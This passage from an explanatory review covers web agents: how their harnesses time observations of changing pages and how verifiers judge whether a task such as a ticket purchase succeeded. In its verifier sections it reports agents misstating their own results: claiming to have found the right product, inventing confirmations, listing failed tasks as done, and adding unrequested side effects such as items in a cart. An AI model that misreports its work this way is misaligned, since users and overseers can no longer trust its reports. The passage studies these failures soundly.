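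Both features are proposals, so there are no results for them, but similar commands are common elsewhere. In HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with servers, a program can add an "If-Match" header to a request so that the server makes a change only if the stored version is still the one the program last read. Many databases accept conditional writes, which Zheng and colleagues used for the guards in their tests, where checking a condition as part of the write took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

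A browser feature would still protect the buyer only against changes on the page, not against a new fare on the airline's server. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which one system checked a user's permission and another made the change. When someone withdrew the permission between the two steps, the change still went through, which made 9.1% of all operations in the test unsafe. Only a limit that the airline's server enforces, such as a maximum price in a site tool, would fully protect the buyer from a fare change.

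## When the agent should look again: waiting, watching and interrupting

Suppose the agent clicks "Buy now" on a $580 ticket and the airline takes eight seconds to charge the card. The harness captures the page two seconds after the click, when the checkout form is still there and nothing on it is moving. The model therefore treats the first click as failed and clicks again, which buys a second ticket unless the airline rejects repeated orders.

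### Too early and too late

The capture at two seconds was a premature observation, meaning that the harness took it before the ready time. Su and colleagues define the ready time as the moment when the change that an action set off is complete. An observation after that moment is late, and the agent has been idle since the ready time.

Late observations mostly waste time, but they can also lose information. If the airline's site shows "Payment declined" for three seconds and then restores the form, a harness that captures the page after five seconds will record the same form as before the click.

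A harness cannot tell when a page is ready just by checking whether it has stopped moving. The checkout page stood still for eight seconds while the browser waited for the airline's reply. A finished page may also keep moving for as long as the tab is open, as the confirmation page might if it carried a rotating hotel advertisement.

### Fixed pauses

The simplest rule is to wait a set time after every action. Su and colleagues found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They also measured how long the screen took to settle after an action. The median was 1.22 seconds and the mean 2.14 seconds, but after one action in a hundred the screen took 15.8 seconds or more. A 10-second pause would therefore be far longer than most actions need and still too short for some.

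To compare waiting rules, they add up the time wasted at each step. With slightly simplified symbols:

Wₖ = max(0, tₖ₊₁ − rₖ) + c · (Pₖ + Sₖ)

Here rₖ is the time the page is ready after action k, and tₖ₊₁ is the time of the next observation. Pₖ is 1 if that observation is premature and 0 otherwise, Sₖ is 1 if the action was stale and 0 otherwise, and c is the time lost on a step when either happens. The wasted time is the time the agent sat idle after the page was ready, plus c for each premature observation or stale action.

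Watching a page to detect when it has settled saves time over a fixed pause when settling times vary widely. Suppose half of all pages settle after one second and half after five, and a spoiled step loses ten seconds. Ignoring stale actions, a one-second pause is too short half the time and wastes an average of 5 seconds per step. A five-second pause is always long enough but wastes an average of 2 seconds. A program that watches the page and takes one second to detect that it has settled wastes 1 second. If every page settled after exactly one second, a one-second pause would waste no time and would be better than the program.

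The formula measures only time, so it gives a stale click on "Buy now" the same penalty as a stale click on a search filter. A waiting rule could therefore score well and still let through an occasional wrong purchase.

### Waiting for the network to go quiet

Some harnesses wait for the browser's signal that a page has loaded. This fails on many modern sites, which replace parts of a page without loading a new one. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an environment for training web agents, monitors network traffic instead. It intercepts XMLHttpRequest and fetch, the two functions that scripts normally use to contact a server, and counts unanswered requests. After each action, the harness waits until the count has stayed at zero for a set period, such as 500 milliseconds. If the time limit passes first, the harness reports to the agent, as an error, that the page never settled.

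This would have prevented the second ticket if the page had sent one request and the answer had taken eight seconds, because the count would have stayed at one until the answer arrived. But if the airline's server replies "pending" at once and the page sends a new request every two seconds, the gaps between requests are longer than 500 milliseconds, and the harness would capture the page during the first gap.

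The opposite failure is also common. Grafana's browser-testing tool, k6, has a similar rule called "networkidle". Its documentation, Grafana's *waitForLoadState(state[, options])*, discourages using the rule because sites with constant traffic may never satisfy it, and recommends checking for specific content on the page instead. For the ticket, a harness could wait until the page shows a booking reference or an error message, although someone has to know in advance what those look like.

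Lu and colleagues report that the same models succeeded more often in their environment than in the original WebArena. GPT-4o's success rate on shopping tasks, for example, rose from 11.1% to 20.0%. Their environment also cleans up the page text and marks which elements are clickable, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the waiting rule.

### Looking only when something happens

Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, question whether an agent needs to read the page after every action at all. In their design, the main model never reads the raw page. A separate model call reads it and returns a short list of the elements that matter for the task. The main model plans several actions from this list, and the harness carries them out one after another. After each action, an ordinary program checks for four signals:

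- The web address has changed.
- A new interactive element, such as a menu or dialog, has appeared.
- The action failed.
- The page has changed for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a cookie banner or a session timeout.

If it finds one, the harness triggers another reading of the page and the main model makes a new plan. Otherwise the next action goes ahead without any model call. Gaur and Lane trace an imagined purchase of headphones for under $200, in which the agent takes 12 actions and reads the page 6 times.

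For the ticket, this could lengthen the check-to-use window. The agent might read a $580 total, then plan to tick the terms box, choose a card and click "Buy now". If the fare rises to $620 after the first action and no signal fires, the agent takes the remaining two actions based on the old price. Gaur and Lane list a price silently updated by a script as a change the detector could miss. Their fourth signal ought to catch some of these updates, since it includes server responses that rewrite page content, but a detector that reacted to all of them would make the agent reread the page constantly. They present the design as a sketch and ran no experiments. A developer who adopts it should at least make the agent reread the page before any payment.

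### Recording what happens between looks

The rules so far change when the agent looks. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the same schedule but records what happens between observations. Its Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI) samples the screen about three times a second and drops any frame in which fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. It attaches up to five of the remaining frames to the next observation, along with a transcript of any speech. At each step, the model also writes a short description of what is new, which stays in its history after the harness discards the images. With AOI, the agent could learn that a "Payment declined" message had appeared and vanished.

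To test it, Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks that require following changing images or sound, such as reading a carousel of reviews or answering a phone call. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 38% to 82%, and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 57%. Two repeat runs with Claude scored 78% and 76%, so 82% is at the high end.

With Claude, 19 of the 44 points came from AOI's prompt layout, which includes a list of page elements, rather than from the extra frames. The method of choosing frames made no measurable difference. The written descriptions added 18 points. The frames added 1 point without the descriptions and 10 with them. With Gemini 3 Flash, the frames lowered AOI's score by 12 points.

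AOI also does not stop an action that the recorded frames show is obsolete, because the model only receives those frames at its next scheduled look and may already have clicked by then. Most models scored lower on games with AOI because the recording made each step slower.

### NightWatch: a small model that watches the screen

NightWatch, built by Su and colleagues, monitors an agent continuously and can intervene. It uses a second, much smaller model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 27 billion in the smaller of the two agents they tested. Given screenshots, this model outputs a probability for each answer to a fixed set of questions, nearly all of them yes-or-no. It never chooses an action or writes any text.

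There are 16 questions, in four groups:

| Group | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Change and stability | Is the screen settled, with nothing loading or half-drawn? |
| Events | Has a new dialog or error message appeared? |
| Target of the pending action | Is the element still there, and is it uncovered? |
| Effect of the last action | Did the action do anything visible? |

The questions don't mention a particular task or application, so the same set works for any of them. A simple program compares ten frames a second and calls the watcher when enough pixels have changed. If the screen stays still, the program calls the watcher about once a second, so that a frozen loading page still gets checked.

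Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into three interventions:

1. **Interrupt.** While the agent is reasoning, the watcher looks for a new dialog, an error or a change of page. If the probability of any of these reaches 0.5, the harness cancels the reasoning and gives the agent the current screen. It ignores changes that the watcher classifies as advertisements or other trivia.
2. **Void.** Just before an action, the watcher compares the area around the target with the same area in the agent's screenshot. If the probability that the target has gone, changed or been covered, or that a new dialog has opened, reaches 0.8, the harness discards the action and the agent decides again.
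3. **Wake.** After an action, the harness waits until the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds. It then takes the next observation if the watcher is at least 99% sure that the screen has settled and puts the chance that it is still loading below 50%. If the watcher does not confirm, the harness looks after a longer quiet spell, or after 10 seconds at most.

The wake rule depends on telling a screen that has finished changing from one that has only paused. Su and colleagues trained the watcher on recordings, which let them look ahead and label a frame as settled if nothing significant changed during the following second. On a separate set of moments just after an action with no visible effect, the watcher woke the agent on 183 of 196 final screens and woke it too early at 1 of 201 other moments. One second is short for a payment, though. If a bank takes eight seconds to decide on a payment,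 the form would count as settled for most of that time unless the page shows a spinner or similar sign.

In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The watcher put the probability that the target had gone at 97%, so the harness voided the click, which would have landed on orange. The agent looked again and got it right.

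The rules allow at most two interrupts and two voids per step so that a busy page cannot stall the agent forever, but a third outdated click would then go through. For a payment, a developer would do better to have the harness stop and ask the user instead.

Like other checks of the click target, the void rule could also miss a rise in the fare. It would detect a new total only if the total was close enough to the button to appear in the close-up.

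### What NightWatch changed in tests

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need changing images but no sound. They ran every task three times. AOI and PUSV, the check that compares screenshots just before a click, served as comparisons. These are the results with the larger agent, MiMo-V2.6-Flash:

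| Measure | Unmodified agent | AOI | PUSV | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature observations, desktop | 9.6% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Stale actions, desktop | 17.4% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Time outside reasoning per desktop task | 197 s | 266 s | 219 s | 133 s |
| Total time per desktop task | 666 s | 789 s | 701 s | 615 s |
| Success, desktop | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Success, web | 39.5% | 37.4% | 33.3% | 44.2% |

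The time savings are the best-supported result. Time outside reasoning fell by 33%, and in a statistical test over the 100 tasks, a difference that large had about a 1 in 40 probability of arising by chance. With the smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, time outside reasoning fell by 41%. Total time fell by only 8% and 11%, respectively, because reasoning takes up most of the time on a task.

Almost all the time saved on the desktop came from waking the agent sooner. NightWatch interrupted the reasoning about once every two tasks and voided an action about once every 33. A version without the watcher, which waited for the pixels to stop changing, spent 180 seconds per task outside reasoning, compared with 113 for NightWatch in the same test.

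The figures for stale actions overstate the danger. Su and colleagues could not tell from their logs whether a change had invalidated an action, so they counted every action that followed a noticeable change anywhere on the screen, with a few exceptions such as changes to the desktop clock. By a stricter measure, which counts only changes at the target, the share fell from 1.2% to 0.8% on the desktop. Most "stale" actions there probably did no harm. The danger was greater on the web tasks, where NightWatch acted on a changed target 15.9% of the time without the void rule and 3.6% of the time with it.

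The web success rates are much less certain. The agent succeeded in 65 of 147 runs (44.2%) with NightWatch and 58 (39.5%) without it. The standard deviation between runs was 4.2 points for the unmodified agent and 5.1 for NightWatch, about the size of the gain. Both solved 53.1% of tasks at least once in three runs. With the smaller agent, the success rate was 34.7% with or without NightWatch. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark's two-second pause in their own software and ran it separately, and this version scored 33.3%, six points below the official one. NightWatch may help on changing web pages, but these runs are not enough to show that it does.

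Su and colleagues left out the audio tasks, where AOI had helped most in Li and Shi's tests, and removed AOI's list of page elements so that every method worked from screenshots alone. These differences may explain why AOI's result here looks inconsistent with Li and Shi's large gains.

The watcher has to be fast as well as accurate, because the page may change again before a slow watcher reports the first change. A 27-billion-parameter model took 7.6 seconds to answer each of the same questions, and the agent using it as a watcher succeeded on 32.7% of the web tasks.

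### Why PUSV did worse on live pages

PUSV scored below the unmodified agent on the web tasks with both models. With the larger model, it succeeded in nine fewer of the 147 runs, and two kinds of task account for the loss. On live dashboards, it succeeded in 14 of 27 runs, compared with 19 for the unmodified agent and 22 for NightWatch. On tasks with short-lived notifications, it succeeded in 6 of 30, compared with 11 for the unmodified agent and 10 for NightWatch.

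A pixel comparison cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong, and a dashboard refreshes constantly. After each cancelled click, the agent has to reason again from a new screenshot, and the dashboard may well have changed again before the next click is ready. If a notification disappears after a few seconds, one unnecessary cancellation can make the agent miss its only chance to respond.

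NightWatch avoids some of this by checking what changed. It also discards less work. On the desktop tasks, it spent 2.5 seconds per task on reasoning that was later cancelled, compared with 15 seconds for PUSV.

### When the page is faster than the model

On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the larger agent failed all three runs with NightWatch and all three without it. On these tasks, it reasoned for an average of 9.1 seconds per action, and the notification or game it was responding to often changed sooner than that. An interrupt gives the agent a fresh screenshot, but the agent still takes several seconds to respond, and changing when it looks won't help if the page changes again in that time.

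One way around this is to do the reasoning beforehand. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, had a model use quiet periods to write a short list of possible events, with an action and a deadline for each. When the screen changed, the same model only had to name the matching event, and the harness carried out the prepared action. They tested this on a page that briefly showed a prompt for one of three keys. When the prompt lasted half a second, the ordinary loop never responded in time in 42 attempts, and the prepared version succeeded in 28.

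The advantage disappeared on more varied tasks. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the ordinary loop solved 7 and the prepared version solved 6. The prepared version did better when the possible responses could be listed in advance, as with dashboard alarms, and worse when the agent needed a value that appeared late, needed a position on the page, or had to take several steps in a row.

Prepared actions also carry risks. In a version with five possible requests, a list of the wrong size sometimes made the agent press the wrong key. An agent looking for a cheap ticket could prepare the rule "if the fare drops to $600 or less, click Buy now", which would commit it to buying before it had seen whether the cheaper fare was refundable and for the right date. Missing a fare is usually a smaller loss than buying an unsuitable ticket, so a purchasing agent has little reason to act in half a second.

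### Waiting for minutes or hours

Suppose the ticket costs $640 today and the user asks the agent to watch the price and buy the ticket if it falls to $600. The agent now spends nearly all its time waiting, and each unnecessary look uses a model call.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading site. The harness plays back a script of events while the agent watches. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end, so agents that give up or guess that they have succeeded fail.

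They compared two tools. With `sleep(time)`, the agent pauses for as long as it chooses and then looks at the page itself. With `wait_for(condition, timeout)`, it describes what it is waiting for in ordinary words, such as "a new email to arrive". The tool then works as follows:

1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Once a second, it captures the text again and finds the parts that have changed, leaving out changes it has already considered.
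3. If there are new changes, it asks the language model whether they meet the condition.
4. It returns control to the agent when the answer is yes or the time runs out.

It also reloads the page from time to time, because some pages show nothing new otherwise. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Measure | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
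| Median cost, up to 10 minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median cost, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time, up to 10 minutes | 51.7 s | 42.3 s |
| Median reaction time, up to 40 minutes | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Agents with `sleep` often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so their costs grew with the length of the wait. Most of their failures on the longer tasks came from stopping too soon. In some runs, GPT-5.4 reported that the event had not happened and then ended the task anyway.

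The `wait_for` tool did worse than `sleep` on tasks that required the agent to act while watching, with 50% success compared with 60% on the shorter version. In one of these tasks, the agent must open each conversation to look for an attachment. The difference may arise because a tool that watches the text of one page would miss an attachment that appears only after a click. Maldaner and colleagues set the timing of events artificially, so the best balance of cost and speed could be different on real websites.

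If the agent finishes responding 50 seconds after the fare drops to $590, the fare may already be back at $640, so the agent still has to read the total at checkout before it buys.

For waits of hours or days, an agent can stop running. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a system at Corvic AI in which an agent writes a note on a shared task board and ends its turn. When something happens, another agent reads the notes and wakes whichever agent was waiting for it. In a simulation, the cost of repeated checking grew about 165-fold as the wait lengthened, while the board's cost stayed the same. A plain program that watched for the event cost even less. To watch a fare, such a program only has to compare the price with 600.

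The agent that read the notes woke nobody by mistake but missed 3.6% of the events it should have acted on. A note could replace the agent's full history only if it listed the facts the agent would need, which for the ticket are the route, the date, the $600 limit and whether an order has already gone through. Hunt and colleagues also looked at 16 real tasks that agents had handed to one another and found that three had failed, though the board listed all three as done.

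## How a verifier decides whether the task was done

The failed tasks on Corvic AI's board showed that an agent's own report is weak evidence that it succeeded, so developers use a verifier to judge the run. For the ticket, the right result may be a purchase within the limit or no purchase.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define a verifier as a function that takes the user's goal g and the trajectory τ and returns a judgment r:

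V(g, τ) → r

In the simplest case, r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can also combine several results, such as a score for how well the agent worked, a verdict on whether the user got what they asked for and a list of mistakes. Verifiers differ mainly in the evidence they examine:

| Type of verifier | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The final state of the site or computer | Rejects valid solutions that its developer did not foresee |
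| Single-prompt model judge | The actions and the last page, or every screenshot | Often accepts the agent's own account |
| Judge that selects screenshots | The actions and the most relevant screenshots | Can overlook a fact outside the selection |
| Rubric-based judge | The most relevant screenshots for each requirement | Needs many model calls |
| Verifier that inspects the environment | The trajectory, then the live site or computer | Needs access after the run, and could change something |

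### Scripts that check the final state

A scripted check is an ordinary program that a developer writes for one task. On a test site whose database the researchers control, the check for the ticket might be:

```
order = the user's latest order
pass if order.flight == "LB-0314" and order.total <= 600
```

The script checks the order itself, so a false claim in the agent's final message cannot change its result. But the script would fail a run in which the agent rightly bought nothing, and it would pass one in which the agent also bought insurance as a separate order. On a live airline site, the researchers could not read the orders.

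Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked OSWorld-Verified's grading scripts by hand on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 desktop tasks. They found that the scripts had passed no failed runs, but two annotators agreed that the scripts had rejected 34 valid ones. In one, the agent had changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the settings menu. In another, it had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". Counting the 34 runs as successes raises the agent's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%.

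Scripts on web benchmarks have missed even more. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The official scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One WebArena script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. Such errors can also change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the scripts gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts rated GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%).

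A model judge that disagrees with a script is therefore not necessarily wrong. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes about 1,000 runs on which scripts and a model judge disagreed 71 times. People who rechecked those runs without knowing the verdicts sided with the model more often than with the scripts.

### Asking a model to read the run

A model judge needs no separate program for each task. In the simplest design, one prompt contains the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, and the model replies with a verdict.

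AgentRewardBench was an early large test of this approach. None of its 12 judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. Their recall, the share of successful runs that they accepted, was better. The GPT-4o judge that read the final accessibility tree had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The scripts had 83.8% precision but 55.9% recall, so they underestimated how often the agents succeeded, while the judges tended to overestimate it.

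Many of the judges' mistakes came from trusting the agent's account. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and told the user it had found the right product. The judge concluded that the agent had bought the cereal. In another task, the agent opened the wrong product but wrote that it came from the second row, as requested. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run.

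Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested later judges on 292 of the same runs, giving them text without screenshots. The general-purpose models were stricter than the earlier judges, with 77% to 89% precision, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of the real successes. They still detected unwanted side effects poorly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 27% and 34%, although only 19 runs contained a side effect.

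Even strong models often misjudge hard cases. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones and desktops. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, barely better than chance. Human annotators had at first disagreed on most of these runs. The judges' most common error was to accept a run in which the agent reported success but had failed.

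### Choosing the screenshots that matter

A long run might contain 100 screenshots. A judge that sees only the last one cannot check which date the agent chose earlier, while a judge that sees all of them may overlook the one with the card fee. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed WebJudge to avoid both problems:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points. For the ticket, these would be the flight, the date, the $600 limit and the completed purchase.
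2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then returns success or failure.

The researchers also created Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people label the runs of six agents. WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini model, agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs. A judge that saw only the final screenshot agreed on 79.5%, and WebVoyager's judge, which sees many screenshots and the agent's final answer, agreed on 78.7%. Both older judges became less reliable as runs grew longer, while WebJudge stayed fairly reliable even at 80 actions.

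*StructAgent* (2026) found a similar result with a newer model. A WebJudge-style verifier matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs. It accepted 7 failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because it often contains invented facts. As a result, WebJudge cannot detect failures such as an agent finding the cheapest fare but never telling the user.

### A good run that leaves the user without a ticket

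An agent may find the right flight but be unable to book it because the airline requires a login and the user has not provided a password. If the agent stops and explains the problem, it has acted well, but the user still has no ticket. A verifier that gives only one verdict must either mark the agent as failing because of the login requirement or report success when no flight was booked.

Rosset and colleagues therefore give each run two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked. It comes from a rubric, a list of requirements with points for each:

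r_proc = points earned ÷ points available

Both sums include only the requirements that applied in that run. The outcome, r_out, is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 if not. The login-wall run receives a full process score and an outcome of 0.

An agent loses no process points for obstacles outside its control, such as a CAPTCHA or a sold-out flight, provided it reports them clearly. It does lose points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, giving up after one attempt or inventing a confirmation. To judge the outcome, Rosset and colleagues assume that users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they never requested.

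An agent can also reach the right result by luck, which matters for safety. It might click "Buy now" without reading the total and happen to pay $580. The user has the right ticket, but the same behaviour could cost them $700 next time. *Hippo* (2026) calls such runs fortuitous successes and uses a model judge to find them among WebArena runs that the benchmark had accepted. The judge matched the human labels on 183 of 194 runs. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or checked its answer on the site, even if the answer was correct. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same run opposite labels, each correct under its own rules.

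### The Universal Verifier, stage by stage

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser-hosting company Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier to produce both results. The main version uses GPT-5.2. For the ticket, it might work as follows:

1. **Write the rubric.** The model reads the instruction, but not the run, and writes separate requirements. Some apply only under a condition:

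   | Requirement | Points | Applies |
   |---|---|---|
   | Find the requested flight and date | 3 | Always |
   | Establish the full price, including fees | 3 | Always |
   | Buy the ticket | 4 | If the total is at most $600 |
   | Buy nothing and tell the user why | 4 | If the total is above $600 |

2. **Rate the screenshots.** The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every requirement.
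3. **Select the evidence.** For each requirement, the program keeps the most relevant screenshots, for example the top five. A page with the card fee can stay in the selection even if it is irrelevant to everything except the price.
4. **Read the evidence.** The model notes what each selected screenshot shows about the requirement, such as a $580 fare and a $25 card fee.
5. **Settle the conditions.** The total is $605, so the requirement to buy the ticket drops out and the requirement to buy nothing counts.
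6. **Check the assumptions.** The model compares what the rubric assumed with what the site actually offered. By this point, it has also scored the run once from the agent's text and actions alone.
7. **Score again with screenshots.** If the agent wrote that the total was $580, the text alone might earn full points for the price. The screenshots show $605, and they take precedence.
8. **Look for side effects.** A separate pass searches for lasting changes that the user did not request, such as insurance or a club membership. It reduces the process score according to how serious they are.
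9. **Judge the outcome.** The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An unrequested side effect almost always means failure.
10. **Diagnose the failure.** The model sorts each mistake into one of 24 types and identifies the step where it happened.

The model writes the rubric before it sees the run. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric at the same time, and it fitted the requirements to whatever the agent had done. Early rubrics also included requirements the user had never stated. In one task, the agent lost points for not providing ticket prices and Spotify links, although the user had asked only for an event and some songs. Better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

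The rubric also penalizes a mistake only once. In another test, an agent had to find the boy-band member with the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but it lost none for the net worth because it had correctly looked up Timberlake's.

The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. In one run, the user asked the agent only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the cart. The human labels in the verifier's main test covered process and outcome, so they cannot be used to measure how many side effects this pass misses. The pass needs its own test because other judges detect side effects poorly.

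This takes a lot of computation. A run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 model calls, although many of them can be made in parallel.

### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifiers with human labels on two sets of runs, which they released as CUAVerifierBench. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106. These are the results for outcomes:

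| Measure | WebJudge, 140 runs | Universal Verifier, 140 runs | WebJudge, 106 runs | Universal Verifier, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted | 22% | 1% | 40% | 8% |
| Successful runs rejected | 33% | 32% | 12% | 31% |
| Agreement with people | 72% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failure, but it rejected about 3 in 10 real successes.

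Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the verifier and the people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a run a success. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most runs have the same label. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs in the second set succeeded, so a verifier that rejected every run would agree with people 83% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The Universal Verifier agreed 88% of the time, and chance would produce about 71% agreement. Its kappa is therefore roughly (0.88 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.59, which differs from the reported 0.58 only through rounding. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), 75 of 81 human labels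 were negative, and a detector with high raw agreement had a kappa of only 0.29.

Two annotators who judged the same runs in the second set had a kappa of 0.57, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Both sets favour the Universal Verifier somewhat. The researchers used the 140 runs to improve its design, so it probably does better on them than it would on new runs. That set also contains only 59 failures. Even if the verifier had accepted none of them, it could still wrongly accept around 5% of failed runs in general.

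The second set has a different problem because annotators could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and the published comparison uses the final labels. Against the labels the annotators first gave on their own, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had labelled successes. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure.

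Some of these changes were clearly right. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and an annotator passed the run, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. Even so, people may defer to a detailed argument, and the same revised labels counted against WebJudge, which may partly explain why its agreement on these Online-Mind2Web runs was 64%, compared with 85.7% in Xue and colleagues' own test. All the runs in both sets came from one small agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B.

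Giving the older judges a stronger model did not close the gap. On the 140 runs, switching WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 reduced false acceptances from 22% to 7%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 33% to 57%, and its kappa fell to 0.33. The same change raised the kappa of WebVoyager's judge from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below 0.64. The newer model mostly made the older judges stricter, which supports the researchers' view that the design accounts for the difference.

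The choice of model still matters within that design. When GPT-5.1 scored the rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written, the verifier accepted 12% of failures and rejected 14% of successes, with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-5.2 suits a developer who wants to avoid false acceptances, and GPT-5.1 may suit one who wants balanced errors. Small differences in kappa mean little, since it ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 in repeated tests with identical prompts.

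### Checking the site itself

A trajectory cannot settle a case that depends on hidden state, such as whether the airline recorded an order that ended on an error page. Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a verifier that can go and look. It works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads the instruction, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions, which might mislead it.
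2. If this is not enough, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it uses the computer itself. It can click through programs, run commands or inspect files.

To check whether an agent had bought a book, VAGEN would open the shop's order page. This takes far fewer steps than buying the book, so an agent can be better at verifying a purchase than at making one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the acting agent completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks, and VAGEN gave the same verdict as the scripts on 83.1% of the runs.

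VAGEN's verdicts matched the human-corrected labels on 92.9% of runs, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the action history and the last 15 screenshots. VAGEN's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 14 of the 125 failed runs (11%) and rejected 5% of the successful ones. Removing its ability to interact with the computer lowered its agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%.

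These tests covered desktops and Android phones, where the researchers controlled the environment. On an airline's site, VAGEN would need the user's signed-in session to see the bookings, and that session would usually let it cancel them too. Cui and colleagues tested a read-only version, but they enforced the limit through the prompt and a second model's judgment. They recommend a sandbox with restricted permissions for real use.

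### How much a "success" verdict is worth

The value of a verdict depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the verifier. If p is the agent's true success rate, m the share of successes the verifier rejects and f the share of failures it accepts, then the share of accepted runs that are real successes is:

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

If 200 of 1,000 runs succeeded, then at the rates measured on the 140 runs, WebJudge would accept 134 of the successes and 176 of the 800 failures, so only 43% of the runs it accepted would be real successes. The Universal Verifier would accept 136 successes and 8 failures, so 94% would be real. The difference comes almost entirely from how many failures each one accepts.

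| Verifier and source of its error rates | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accepted runs that succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, 140 runs | 134 | 176 | 43% | 31% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 runs | 136 | 8 | 94% | 14% |
| WebJudge, 106 runs | 176 | 320 | 35% | 50% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 runs | 138 | 64 | 68% | 20% |

The true success rate is 20% in every row. In the last row, the reported rate is almost exactly right only because the 62 rejected successes and 64 accepted failures nearly cancel. A benchmark score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, but someone who wants to know whether their own ticket exists depends on an individual verdict.

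The choice of verifier changes published scores a great deal. Rosset and colleagues judged the same runs with each benchmark's own verifier and with theirs:

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's verifier | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |

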